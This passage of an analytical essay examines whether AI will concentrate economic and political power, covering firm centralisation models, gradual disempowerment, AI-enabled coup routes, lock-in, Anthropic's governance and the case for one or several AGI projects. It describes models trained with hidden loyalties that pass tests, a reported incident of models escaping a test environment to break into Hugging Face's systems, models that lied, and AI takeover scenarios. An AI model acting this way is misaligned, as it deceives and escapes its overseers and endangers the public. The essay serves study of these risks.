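But K measures how many local businesses headquarters can coordinate well, and coordinating them is harder than reading their records. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* quotes Simon's 1971 warning that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention". AI may also add to what headquarters has to process. If local managers use it to change menus weekly and open new branches, N and the pace of change could rise along with K. With 200 cafés and a capacity of 50, the threshold is still about 4.8.

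Local knowledge also goes out of date as tastes change, so someone has to keep gathering it. A local manager whose discoveries go straight to headquarters may stop looking for them, which is the loss of incentive that central ownership causes in the model. Sensors and sales data can replace some of this effort, but they don't show what customers would have bought if someone had offered it.

### The evidence from retailing

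Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, described the store manager's job as "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers used the sales data to decide what each store would stock and how much of it.

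Retailing as a whole became more concentrated over the same decades. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. The four largest firms' share of the sector rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across industries, companies that invest heavily in information technology have also tended to grow, mainly in sales rather than staff.

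This evidence makes the mechanism plausible, but it cannot show what advanced AI will do. Most of it concerns barcodes, databases and satellite links, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful systems. Retail concentration also has other possible causes, including investors who buy up small chains and merge them. A company's market share also does not show who makes decisions inside it, since chains of any size can give their managers wide discretion or none.

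### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions would stay local.

- Some knowledge is hard to codify. People still have advantages in reading faces, handling objects and dealing with rare cases for which there is little data.
- Messages take time. A drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds, and a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth.
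- Contracts between machines would also be incomplete. A local AI system may need authority to act when something happens that nobody planned for.
- Law can limit centralisation through competition rules, privacy rules and licences that require a human professional.
- People may want a human to make certain decisions, such as a judge passing sentence, even if a machine could make them as well.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the first two to matter less as AI improves, and to cover a shrinking share of the economy. That is reasonable for rare medical cases, where a model can accumulate examples from many hospitals. It is less convincing for Hayek's examples, which depend on change. They acknowledge that local decisions may have an advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation, and the spread of advanced AI could be such a period, possibly a long one. Their published abstract is also more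 cautious than the working paper's, in which powerful AI shifts control towards the centre. In the published version, it "can shift" control, and "choices and conditions" can still favour decentralisation.

### The same tools in local hands

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the model, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could equally move knowledge from the centre to local decision-makers. In a franchise, headquarters often has the skills that are hardest to write down, such as marketing and managing suppliers, while a manual already covers much of what the local manager does. A restaurant owner with advanced AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task.

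Brynjolfsson and Hitzig anticipate part of this objection. They agree that headquarters' knowledge could move to local managers, but think central ownership would still have the advantage where coordination matters greatly. In the model, local managers' use of AI raises α. With two managers, increasing α from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the threshold from 1.6 to 2.8. Whether AI centralises therefore depends on how much it raises local autonomy relative to the coordination gain and headquarters' capacity, and nobody has measured all three.

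*The distinct effects of information technology and communication technology on firm organization* (2014) examined American and European manufacturers. It found that tools that gave plant managers and workers better information were associated with more autonomy, while tools that improved communication had a centralising effect. AI can do both, since it can answer a manager's question on the spot and give head office a summary of everything the manager does.

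Goldfarb also argues that businesses can coordinate without a common owner. Shopify, for example, gives small sellers tools for payments and logistics but leaves them to decide what to sell. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that governed shared fisheries and irrigation systems themselves. The model mostly excludes such arrangements because its managers cannot cooperate without headquarters. It therefore omits the second half of Hayek's case, that prices coordinate people without anyone directing them.

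This omission could matter more as AI improves. One reason to have a headquarters is that 100 managers need only 100 links to the centre, compared with 9,900 if each deals separately with all the others. If AI agents made those separate dealings easy, central ownership would lose some of its advantage. A platform is only a partial substitute, though. Its sellers control their own stock but only have access to the software, and its owner can change the terms. They also depend on AI suppliers, and the high fixed cost of training favours large developers in that industry.

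### Newer evidence on AI and firm size

Large companies have been quicker to adopt AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI in at least one business function. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern among American public companies. Those in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, although larger adopters used it less per employee. Bonney and colleagues also note that employees sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it, which measures of formal adoption can miss.

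Wider use of AI by large firms has not always coincided with greater market concentration. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) measured each American industry's use of AI by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in that share was associated with a rise of about 30% in the industry's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration. Between 2019 and 2025, the association was close to zero.

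The paper explains the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms adopt first and gain market share. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of that share back. Concentration starts to fall once about 15% of firms use AI, slightly below the current American rate. That margin is small, the paper is an incomplete draft, and the measure would miss a shop that only subscribes to a chatbot. Markups, the gap between prices and costs, also kept growing faster in industries where AI use grew faster, so weaker concentration need not mean lower profits for large firms.

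Evidence from China points more clearly towards small firms. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied more than 12 million company registrations from 2021 to 2024. They compared neighbourhoods that had AI patents before 2020 with others in the same city that did not. After ChatGPT's release, the neighbourhoods with AI patents gained about 51,000 additional firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms nationwide. Small firms accounted for the entire increase, and fewer large ones entered. Founding teams also became smaller. These figures show that more businesses started, but not how many survived or took sales from established companies.

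The effect may differ between companies that use AI and companies that develop it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises a 2026 OECD study that found no association between adopting non-generative AI and rising market power. But where a few firms held most AI patents, sales were more concentrated and markups grew faster. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that studies can reach different conclusions because some measure the invention of AI and others measure its use.

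None of these studies directly tests whether AI takes decisions away from local managers. Such a test would have to allow for the possibility that centralisation leads firms to adopt AI. Knowledge at Wharton describes a theoretical model by Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim in which centralised firms are more likely to automate tasks in their divisions. If the model is right, AI could be most common in centralised firms even if it did not cause them to centralise.

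### Liberty and the correction of errors

Suppose central ownership raised the combined surplus of 100 cafés from $10 million to $10.5 million a year. By Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's measure, central ownership would be better even if every manager became an employee carrying out someone else's plan. Hayek also valued people's freedom to choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge and skill, which surplus does not measure. The owners could share the extra $500,000 with the managers, but that would not restore the managers' authority. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also recognise the wider risk that economic centralisation could lead to political centralisation.

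The model also excludes harmful central decisions. The coordination gain is never less than 1, so joint direction never makes a manager's effort less valuable. In practice, headquarters can be wrong about all its cafés at once. Suppose it chooses a bad menu 5% of the time, while managers choosing independently do so 10% of the time. Headquarters does better on average, with five bad menus expected per hundred cafés instead of ten. But when it fails, all 100 cafés have the bad menu, and none has a better one that would reveal the mistake. If the managers choose, about ten get it wrong and can copy the other ninety.

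For menus, the lower average may well be worth the occasional bad year. For a hospital system or a government, a failure everywhere at once could be much worse than many small ones. Local choice protects against this only if the choices are independent, and managers who all follow the same model's advice may make the same mistake. The answer can also differ between decisions within one organisation. A ministry might buy computing power for all its schools, because bulk buying saves money, but let teachers decide how to use a tutoring model, because they would be the first to notice if it confused their pupils.

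## What concentrated control makes possible

Once head office can run a café without the manager's local knowledge, it has less reason to care what she wants. Advanced AI could put whole populations in her position. If governments and companies no longer needed most people's work, taxes or obedience, whoever controlled the AI could stop taking their wishes into account. The argument for this danger assumes that AI systems do what their operators want. It has four premises:

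1. Rulers and owners have needed many people's cooperation.
2. AI can replace that cooperation.
3. People whom the powerful no longer need lose their leverage.
4. The change may be irreversible.

If all of these are true, a country could lose self-government while its constitution stayed in force and its AI worked exactly as designed.

### Why rulers have needed cooperation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens largely because they depended on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments built schools and extended political rights to get educated workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and those people can refuse an order or join a coup.

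Large enterprises have depended on people too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An employer of this size has to pay or persuade its workers, any of whom can resign, strike or talk to a journalist.

This dependence has not always protected people. The Khmer Rouge relied on human soldiers and officials, yet it murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have done abhorrent things, but argue that regimes that fail to meet basic human needs eventually collapse. History therefore supports the idea that rulers who need people can't treat them terribly forever. It is weaker evidence that such rulers will let people govern themselves.

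### Replacing the people who could refuse

A simple model shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a seizure of power needs n people, all of whom must cooperate, and each independently refuses with probability p. It succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the results are as follows.

| People needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 5 | 77% |

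If AI does the work of 95 of the 100 people, a plot that would almost certainly have failed will probably succeed, even though the plotters are no more persuasive.

Assuming that people decide independently exaggerates this effect. Real soldiers and officials watch one another, because joining a failed coup or opposing a successful one is dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that the coup looks unstoppable and everyone goes along with it, and that otherwise each person decides independently. The coup that needs 100 people then succeeds about 50% of the time, and the one that needs five succeeds about 89% of the time. The smaller coup is still more likely to succeed, but by a factor of less than two instead of about 130.

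The model also assumes that a single refusal would stop the plot. If the plotters could carry on despite ten refusals among the 100, they would succeed about 99% of the time without any AI. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

AI systems are even less independent than soldiers. A million copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy refuses an illegal order, the others probably will too. If five people remain and the model has a 90% chance of refusing, the coup succeeds about 8% of the time. A model trained to obey the law could therefore restore much of the protection that 95 people used to provide. But whoever trains the model could remove that protection from every copy at once, which nobody could do with 95 people.

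One objection to the premise that AI can replace cooperation is that institutions will adopt it slowly, as most American firms have done. Armies have reason to be more careful than firms, since a faulty weapon can kill their own soldiers. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but all human occupations only by 2116. People who suspected that AI had goals of its own would deploy less of it, and would-be dictators might avoid it for fear that it would turn on them.

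Slow adoption by businesses would do more to protect workers than to prevent a coup, because plotters would need AI in only a few institutions, such as the armed forces and communications networks. Rivalry between states could also push armies to adopt AI before testing it properly. Still, every year of delay gives legislatures and commanders time to decide whose orders these systems should follow.

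### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. In the first, a few people have exclusive access to the best systems. Companies already use some unreleased models. If a developer automated its own research and pulled far ahead, its leaders could direct millions of AI workers to plan strategy, find weaknesses in military computers or design weapons. Everyone else, including the government, would have only weaker systems to help them notice the attempt and respond.

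Another route is a hidden loyalty. An insider could train a model to serve one person while behaving normally in tests. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty to them. Governments and armies buy those successors, and years later the systems act together for that person, whom their users never agreed to serve. Auditors could look for hidden loyalties, but they would have trouble finding one if the developer's models were much more sophisticated than their own.

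A head of state could also replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to him. The government would train military systems to obey its leader instead of the law. This requires no technical deception, but the leader would need people's cooperation at first, because engineers have to build the systems and commanders have to accept them.

Existing law is a stronger defence against open loyalty than against the other two routes. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and a legislature can refuse to pay for weapons that obey one person. But courts and legislatures can't easily object to a loyalty they don't know about, or assess a model they have never seen. Laws also need people to enforce them, and AI may replace some of those people. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by executives harder but a coup by officials easier.

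### Losing leverage without a coup

People could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. In their account, people keep institutions working for them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also simply because institutions can't function without them. American workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. If AI took over most work, people would have less income to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

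Competition would drive the process. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and may lose its customers. A government may likewise fear falling behind a rival state. Each step can be sensible for the organisation that takes it, and most people might get richer for a while. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

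*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago argues that AGI resembles coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because only very wealthy actors can develop it and a few of them will control it.

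An example with invented numbers illustrates the change in incentives. Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year on schools, and the better-educated workforce pays an extra $150 billion a year in taxes. Even a ruler who cares only about revenue will keep the schools. If AI takes over most work and the extra taxes fall to $15 billion, the schools lose the government $85 billion a year. The ruler will then keep them only if he cares about the pupils or someone can force him to pay.

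Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse, because it has both oil and a strong democracy. Nusrat Molla of Princeton's Andlinger Center describes a consensus that strong institutions are needed to prevent the curse. But Molla also notes that many studies find resource wealth weakens institutions, because governments that don't need to tax people face less demand for accountability. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, which the essays contrast, differ in too many ways to show that institutions caused their different outcomes. The oil analogy is good evidence that this pressure on institutions exists, but a weak basis for estimating how often countries give in to it. It may also understate the problem with AI, since oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

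### Mann's four sources of power

The sociologist Michael Mann identifies four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. Distinguishing them helps show how much AI would have to replace.

| Source of power | Whom the powerful have needed | What AI could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Writers, teachers and clergy who persuade others | Produce personalised persuasion and slanted advice |
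| Economic | Workers and customers | Do the work and buy from other AI-run businesses |
| Military | Soldiers and police who obey | Operate weapons and surveillance |
| Political | Officials who apply the law | Draft rules and carry them out |

Each source of power can help its holder gain the others, as when a rich company pays for lobbying. But different people have often held them, and billionaires, for example, seldom command armies. AI could weaken this separation because the same models and data centres can provide all four kinds of labour. A company that controlled them could make money, shape what people believe and run much of a government's administration under contract.

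Because of this separation, a population that had lost its economic power might still have leverage through votes and a sympathetic army. It could use them to tax AI profits, keep human officers in command, or reserve certain jobs for people. 80,000 Hours accepts that the electorate, the press and civil society will fight to keep their power if they can see what is happening. But it worries that they may not see it, because people may get their information from AI advisers biased in favour of the companies that built them. Progress could also be so fast that an election every few years comes too late to matter.

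In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers and assume that feedback always makes matters worse, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may organise better, as American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's labour protections and China's party control would each shape how AI spreads.

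This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or uniform across the world, but a weaker one to expect people to keep their power. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the party control that might soften AI's effects in China is itself a form of concentrated power. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers. To succeed, resistance probably has to come early, while people still have work to withhold, and secure rights that outlast that leverage.

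### How a lead could become permanent

Past tyrannies have ended because people rebelled, the ruler died or another state intervened. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove all three possibilities. People could not stop an automated economy by striking or defeat an automated army by rising up. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death. If one regime ruled the whole world, no outside power could challenge it. The result would be permanent lock-in, a distribution of power or a set of values that nobody can change. If the Romans had locked in their values, for example, their views on slavery might still be law.

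Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could reach such a position. The project must decide what its AI should value and whom it should obey, and the obvious choice is to give its own governing board the final say. If AGI then improves itself very quickly, in an intelligence explosion, the board controls systems far more capable than anyone else's. The board might use them to automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, sabotage rival projects, or claim resources in space before anyone else could reach them.

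The project could also give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to elected leaders. But that would be the project's choice, so everyone else would depend on its goodwill, which is a loss of freedom even if the goodwill never fails. There are also reasons to expect that goodwill to fail. People behave well partly because they need others who have similar power and can object, and a board that needed nobody would not face that pressure. The board would also attract people who wanted power for its own sake. Several projects of similar strength could restrain one another, unless they colluded.

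Rival developers are therefore a serious obstacle to permanent lock-in. Three companies are nearly level, and open-weight models are only about three months behind. But the same lead in time gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. A three-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every half-month. The near-tie is reassuring if progress continues at an ordinary pace, but much less so if there is an intelligence explosion, and nobody knows how fast one would be or how long it would last.

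A country could also pull ahead more slowly, by outgrowing the rest of the world. If it started with a quarter of world output and grew by 30% a year while the others grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 25 years. That is long enough for other countries to copy its technology, restrict its trade or threaten war, so the country would have to keep its monopoly for decades.

Military power is another obstacle, especially for a company. Forethought considers a private developer the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government's project would not face that check at home, but other countries could still threaten war or cut off parts needed to make chips unless it shared its models. A coalition of governments would be harder to threaten, particularly if it included the whole chip supply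 chain, although its members could restrain one another. Forethought calls these scenarios speculative and says the outcome could also be uneventful, with competitors soon catching up and existing governments coping.

Lock-in seems less stable when several actors hold power. A chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* warns that today's power structures could become permanent, with no way for anyone to rise. The commenter who questioned the Norway comparison doubts this too, because it seems to require a handful of actors to keep their AGIs roughly equal indefinitely. If AI kept improving, one of them might overtake the others. That would end the existing power structure, but most people might be no better off under the winner.

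### Control inside Anthropic

A developer's legal structure partly determines how many people must agree before it can act. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned public share sale, describes formal control as divided between a trust and the company's seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold another, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Neither share carries a right to profits.

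Anthropic's public shareholders will have almost no say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the votes. If no majority of the founders agrees, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the votes of the ordinary shares. The founders' special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

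The founders' votes do not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, and Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own about 10% of the company. All have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. Other technology founders have kept control with far larger stakes. Elon Musk has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX and about 42% of the rights to its cash flow, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

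Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially independent of the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. Four of the five seats are filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trustees choose their own successors, so neither the public nor any elected official chooses the people who appoint most of the board.

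The trust is a limited check on the founders and works mainly through its choice of directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Before the filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors held a termination power. But loops found no such power in the company's charter at the time and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

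Popular AI notes that this structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, and a developer that answered to those investors might take more risks. But the founders and current trustees are only eleven people, and together they can elect the entire board.

For now, those eleven people can't run Anthropic without the staff who train, test and operate its models, and who can refuse or resign. Anthropic also plans to give employees other than the founders a class of shares with votes on limited matters. If its models took over most of the staff's work, fewer people could refuse, and fewer would hold those shares. The company's legal structure could stay the same while the number of people whose cooperation it needed fell from thousands towards eleven.

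## The case for fewer hands, and the replies

If only a few people hold advanced AI, they may be able to dominate everyone else. Supporters of concentration think it would be more dangerous for thousands of groups to hold it, because a single reckless or malicious group could cause a catastrophe. Their case depends on how much damage one holder could do, how likely anyone is to do it, and how well the rest of the world could defend itself.

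### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far by luck, and that people cannot uninvent a technology.

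Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose that anyone could instead make one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Very few people want to destroy a city, but among billions there would probably be hundreds. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries and spy on everyone.

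The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

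Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis concerns technology in general, but it bears on the distribution of AI because a model that could do the work of an expert virologist or hacker would give that ability to everyone who controlled a copy.

The danger depends on how many people could cause an incident and how much damage each incident would do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

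Bostrom argues that a general defence against "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Whoever ran such a system would have enormous power over everyone else, so the defence could replace one catastrophe with another. His narrower proposals are easier to accept. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. This would concentrate control of one dangerous input to biological weapons while leaving AI widely distributed.

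### How risk grows with the number of holders

If each of n holders independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, the results are as follows.

| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

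A coup that needs many people is likely to fail, but each additional holder of AI is another person who could start a disaster.

The calculation assumes holders act independently. If they all ran the same model and a flaw in it caused the danger, they might all fail together, and adding holders would hardly change the chance of a failure. Deliberate attacks are probably closer to independent, but Bostrom expects one attack to inspire others, which would make the true figure higher than the calculated one.

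It also assumes that all the holders are equally capable. A thousand schools with small tutoring models pose far less risk than a thousand laboratories with frontier models. The relevant number is how many holders have a dangerous model and the skill and materials to use it. That number could grow quickly, because the price of any given AI capability falls fast.

The calculation's most important assumption is that nobody can defend against an attack. If defences stopped 99% of attempts, a thousand holders would pose about the same risk as ten would with no defences. The 0.1% figure is also invented. If the true figure were a hundred times smaller, the combined risk from a thousand holders would again be only about 1% a year, even without defences. The calculation is a good reason not to judge wide distribution by how the average holder behaves, but it can't show how many holders are too many.

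### Racing, theft and release

Competition can make even well-meaning holders dangerous. Suppose two developers each want to spend six months on safety testing, but only if the other does too. A developer that pauses to test alone loses customers, and its rival still releases an untested model, so neither pauses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among American developers that they may soon need to slow down but that none can risk doing so alone. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the developers to coordinate their pace.

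Racing is a better argument against having several frontier developers than against spreading AI among schools or hospitals, which are not trying to build frontier models. It is also a reason for rules that bind every developer, and such rules would not require developers to merge.

Thieves also benefit from having more targets. A reader commenting on an essay by Davidson and Hadshar gives an example with invented numbers. If a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single central project, but a 33% chance with each of three separate projects, the chance of at least one theft from the three is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance of theft from each would have to fall to about 21%. The calculation again assumes independence, and it treats all thefts as equally harmful.

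When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. A company that runs a closed model can refuse customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. After publishing the weights, a developer can do none of these things, and other people can remove the model's safeguards.

An accident in 2026 made these concerns less hypothetical. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. This is strong evidence that frontier models can break into real organisations' systems, but not of how often people would use them to do so. OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it, which it could not have done if thousands of people had already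 downloaded the model.

The same incident also counts against relying on a few holders. The failure happened at OpenAI, one of the world's best-resourced developers, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Even with only a few capable holders, the world would still need capable defenders outside that group.

### One Western project or several

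The most concentrated arrangement under serious discussion is a single Western project to build AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares this with having several. "Western" in the essay mostly means American. Governments could merge the existing projects or close all but the leading one. Either way, only one organisation would do pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data.

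A single Western AI project would have no Western rivals and so less reason to neglect safety. This benefit might be modest, because teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research and make safer products, at least if customers can tell which products are safer.

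**Racing with China.** Pooling America's computing power in a single project might increase its lead over China, and a large lead would let the country pause at a dangerous moment without falling behind. But pooling could also prompt China to centralise, or to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the project. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, it might find pausing politically difficult even when well ahead. Hadshar and Davidson can't tell whether the race would become more or less intense.

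On power concentration, they are more confident that a single project would be worse. Outsiders would have less access to advanced AI because the project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors. Fewer independent experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, and the project would be closer to the government, which would increase the risk of a coup. Designers could add checks, such as letting many companies sell access to the project's models, but a powerful project might ignore them. Unlike a company with competitors, which has to keep selling to survive, a monopoly would sell access only because a policy required it.

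**Security.** One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with. But it would also be a more tempting target and might attract serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. In the discussion of the essay, its defenders give the example of three companies with 100 employees each. If the government replaced them with a project of 1,000 people, spies would have more people to recruit. The government could also protect several projects, perhaps two to five.

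They tentatively conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They stress that this is very uncertain and could be wrong if, for instance, only a single project can be made secure, regulation can't restrain several companies, or China lacks the chips to speed up in response. They are more confident that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. An accountable monopoly could be better than several companies under useless regulation.

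### The objection from AI takeover

The essay gives heavy weight to the danger of concentrated power, partly because it puts the probability of doom from misalignment below 10%. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended, and in an AI takeover such systems escape human control. People who think a takeover is much more likely may reach the opposite conclusion. A small group can use AI to seize power only if the AI obeys it, so the danger of such a seizure should count for less if obedience is less likely.

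One critic in the discussion applies Bostrom's urn to AGI. Each project draws an AI that may be aligned or misaligned, so more projects mean more draws, even if they don't race. The critic also thinks destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, in which case an aligned AI might not be able to undo the harm a misaligned one does.

A defender of the paper replied that one good project could save the rest. It might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce experiments that convinced other developers and governments that the usual training methods were dangerous. The best of five companies might be more likely to do this than a monopoly. The critic doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors, and later pointed out that several had released models that blatantly lied and that customers had used them anyway. By then the defender had become more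 worried about racing, and thought two projects were probably better than one but also better than six.

That position makes sense if adding projects increases one danger and reduces another. Suppose the chance that someone uses AI to seize power is 5% with one project and falls in proportion to the number of projects. Suppose also that each project independently has some chance of building a misaligned AI that takes over. The table gives the chance that at least one of these disasters happens.

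| Chance of takeover from each project | One project | Two projects | Six projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 1% | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| 5% | 10% | 12% | 27% |

All these numbers are invented, but they show how much the safest number of projects depends on the takeover estimate. Six projects are safest in the top row, two in the middle row and one in the bottom row. A total takeover risk below 10% doesn't always make several projects safer than one. Two projects with a 5% risk each have a combined takeover risk just under 10%, but a single project would still be slightly safer by this calculation.

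Another critic argues that centralising would slow AI development enormously, giving researchers more time to solve alignment. The historical evidence is mixed. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb quickly, but it replaced hardly any existing Western effort. Commenters disagree about whether centralised funding caused decades of slow progress in nuclear fusion or whether fusion was just hard. A government that wanted to beat China might also not let a merged AI project stay slow.

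### One restricted project and many firms

Forethought briefly suggests a hybrid, which a comment on the essay describes in more detail. A single project would pretrain models, test them for catastrophic risks, and do any further training those tasks required. The law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five private companies would then adapt its models, build products and compete to sell them.

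The proposal would end the race between Western developers over pretraining while keeping competition among the companies that customers deal with. The project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or spend vast profits on political lobbying. But the project or its government would set the terms on which companies had access to its models, and somebody would have to enforce those terms against the most capable AI developer in the West. The project would also have AI systems for its own research before anyone else could use them, and that early access is one route to a coup. The proposal's supporters accept that the project's power may be hard to limit.

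One way to limit other companies' dependence on the restricted project would be to share weights as well as access. For a leading developer in a competitive market, the essay suggests a duty to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. If the restricted project had a similar duty, companies it cut off would still have working copies, but thieves could steal the weights from more places.

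Governments could instead let several projects continue, but require each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. One critic regards this as still a form of centralisation. But a body that can only withhold approval is less dangerous than one that also owns the only frontier model, provided that someone can overrule or replace it.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes an international AGI project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States would lead the project and run it day to day, while other countries would have real influence over a few decisions. One paper in the series proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially those for automating AI research, and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Its author isn't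 sure that developers could separate the two.

### Defence as an alternative to concentration

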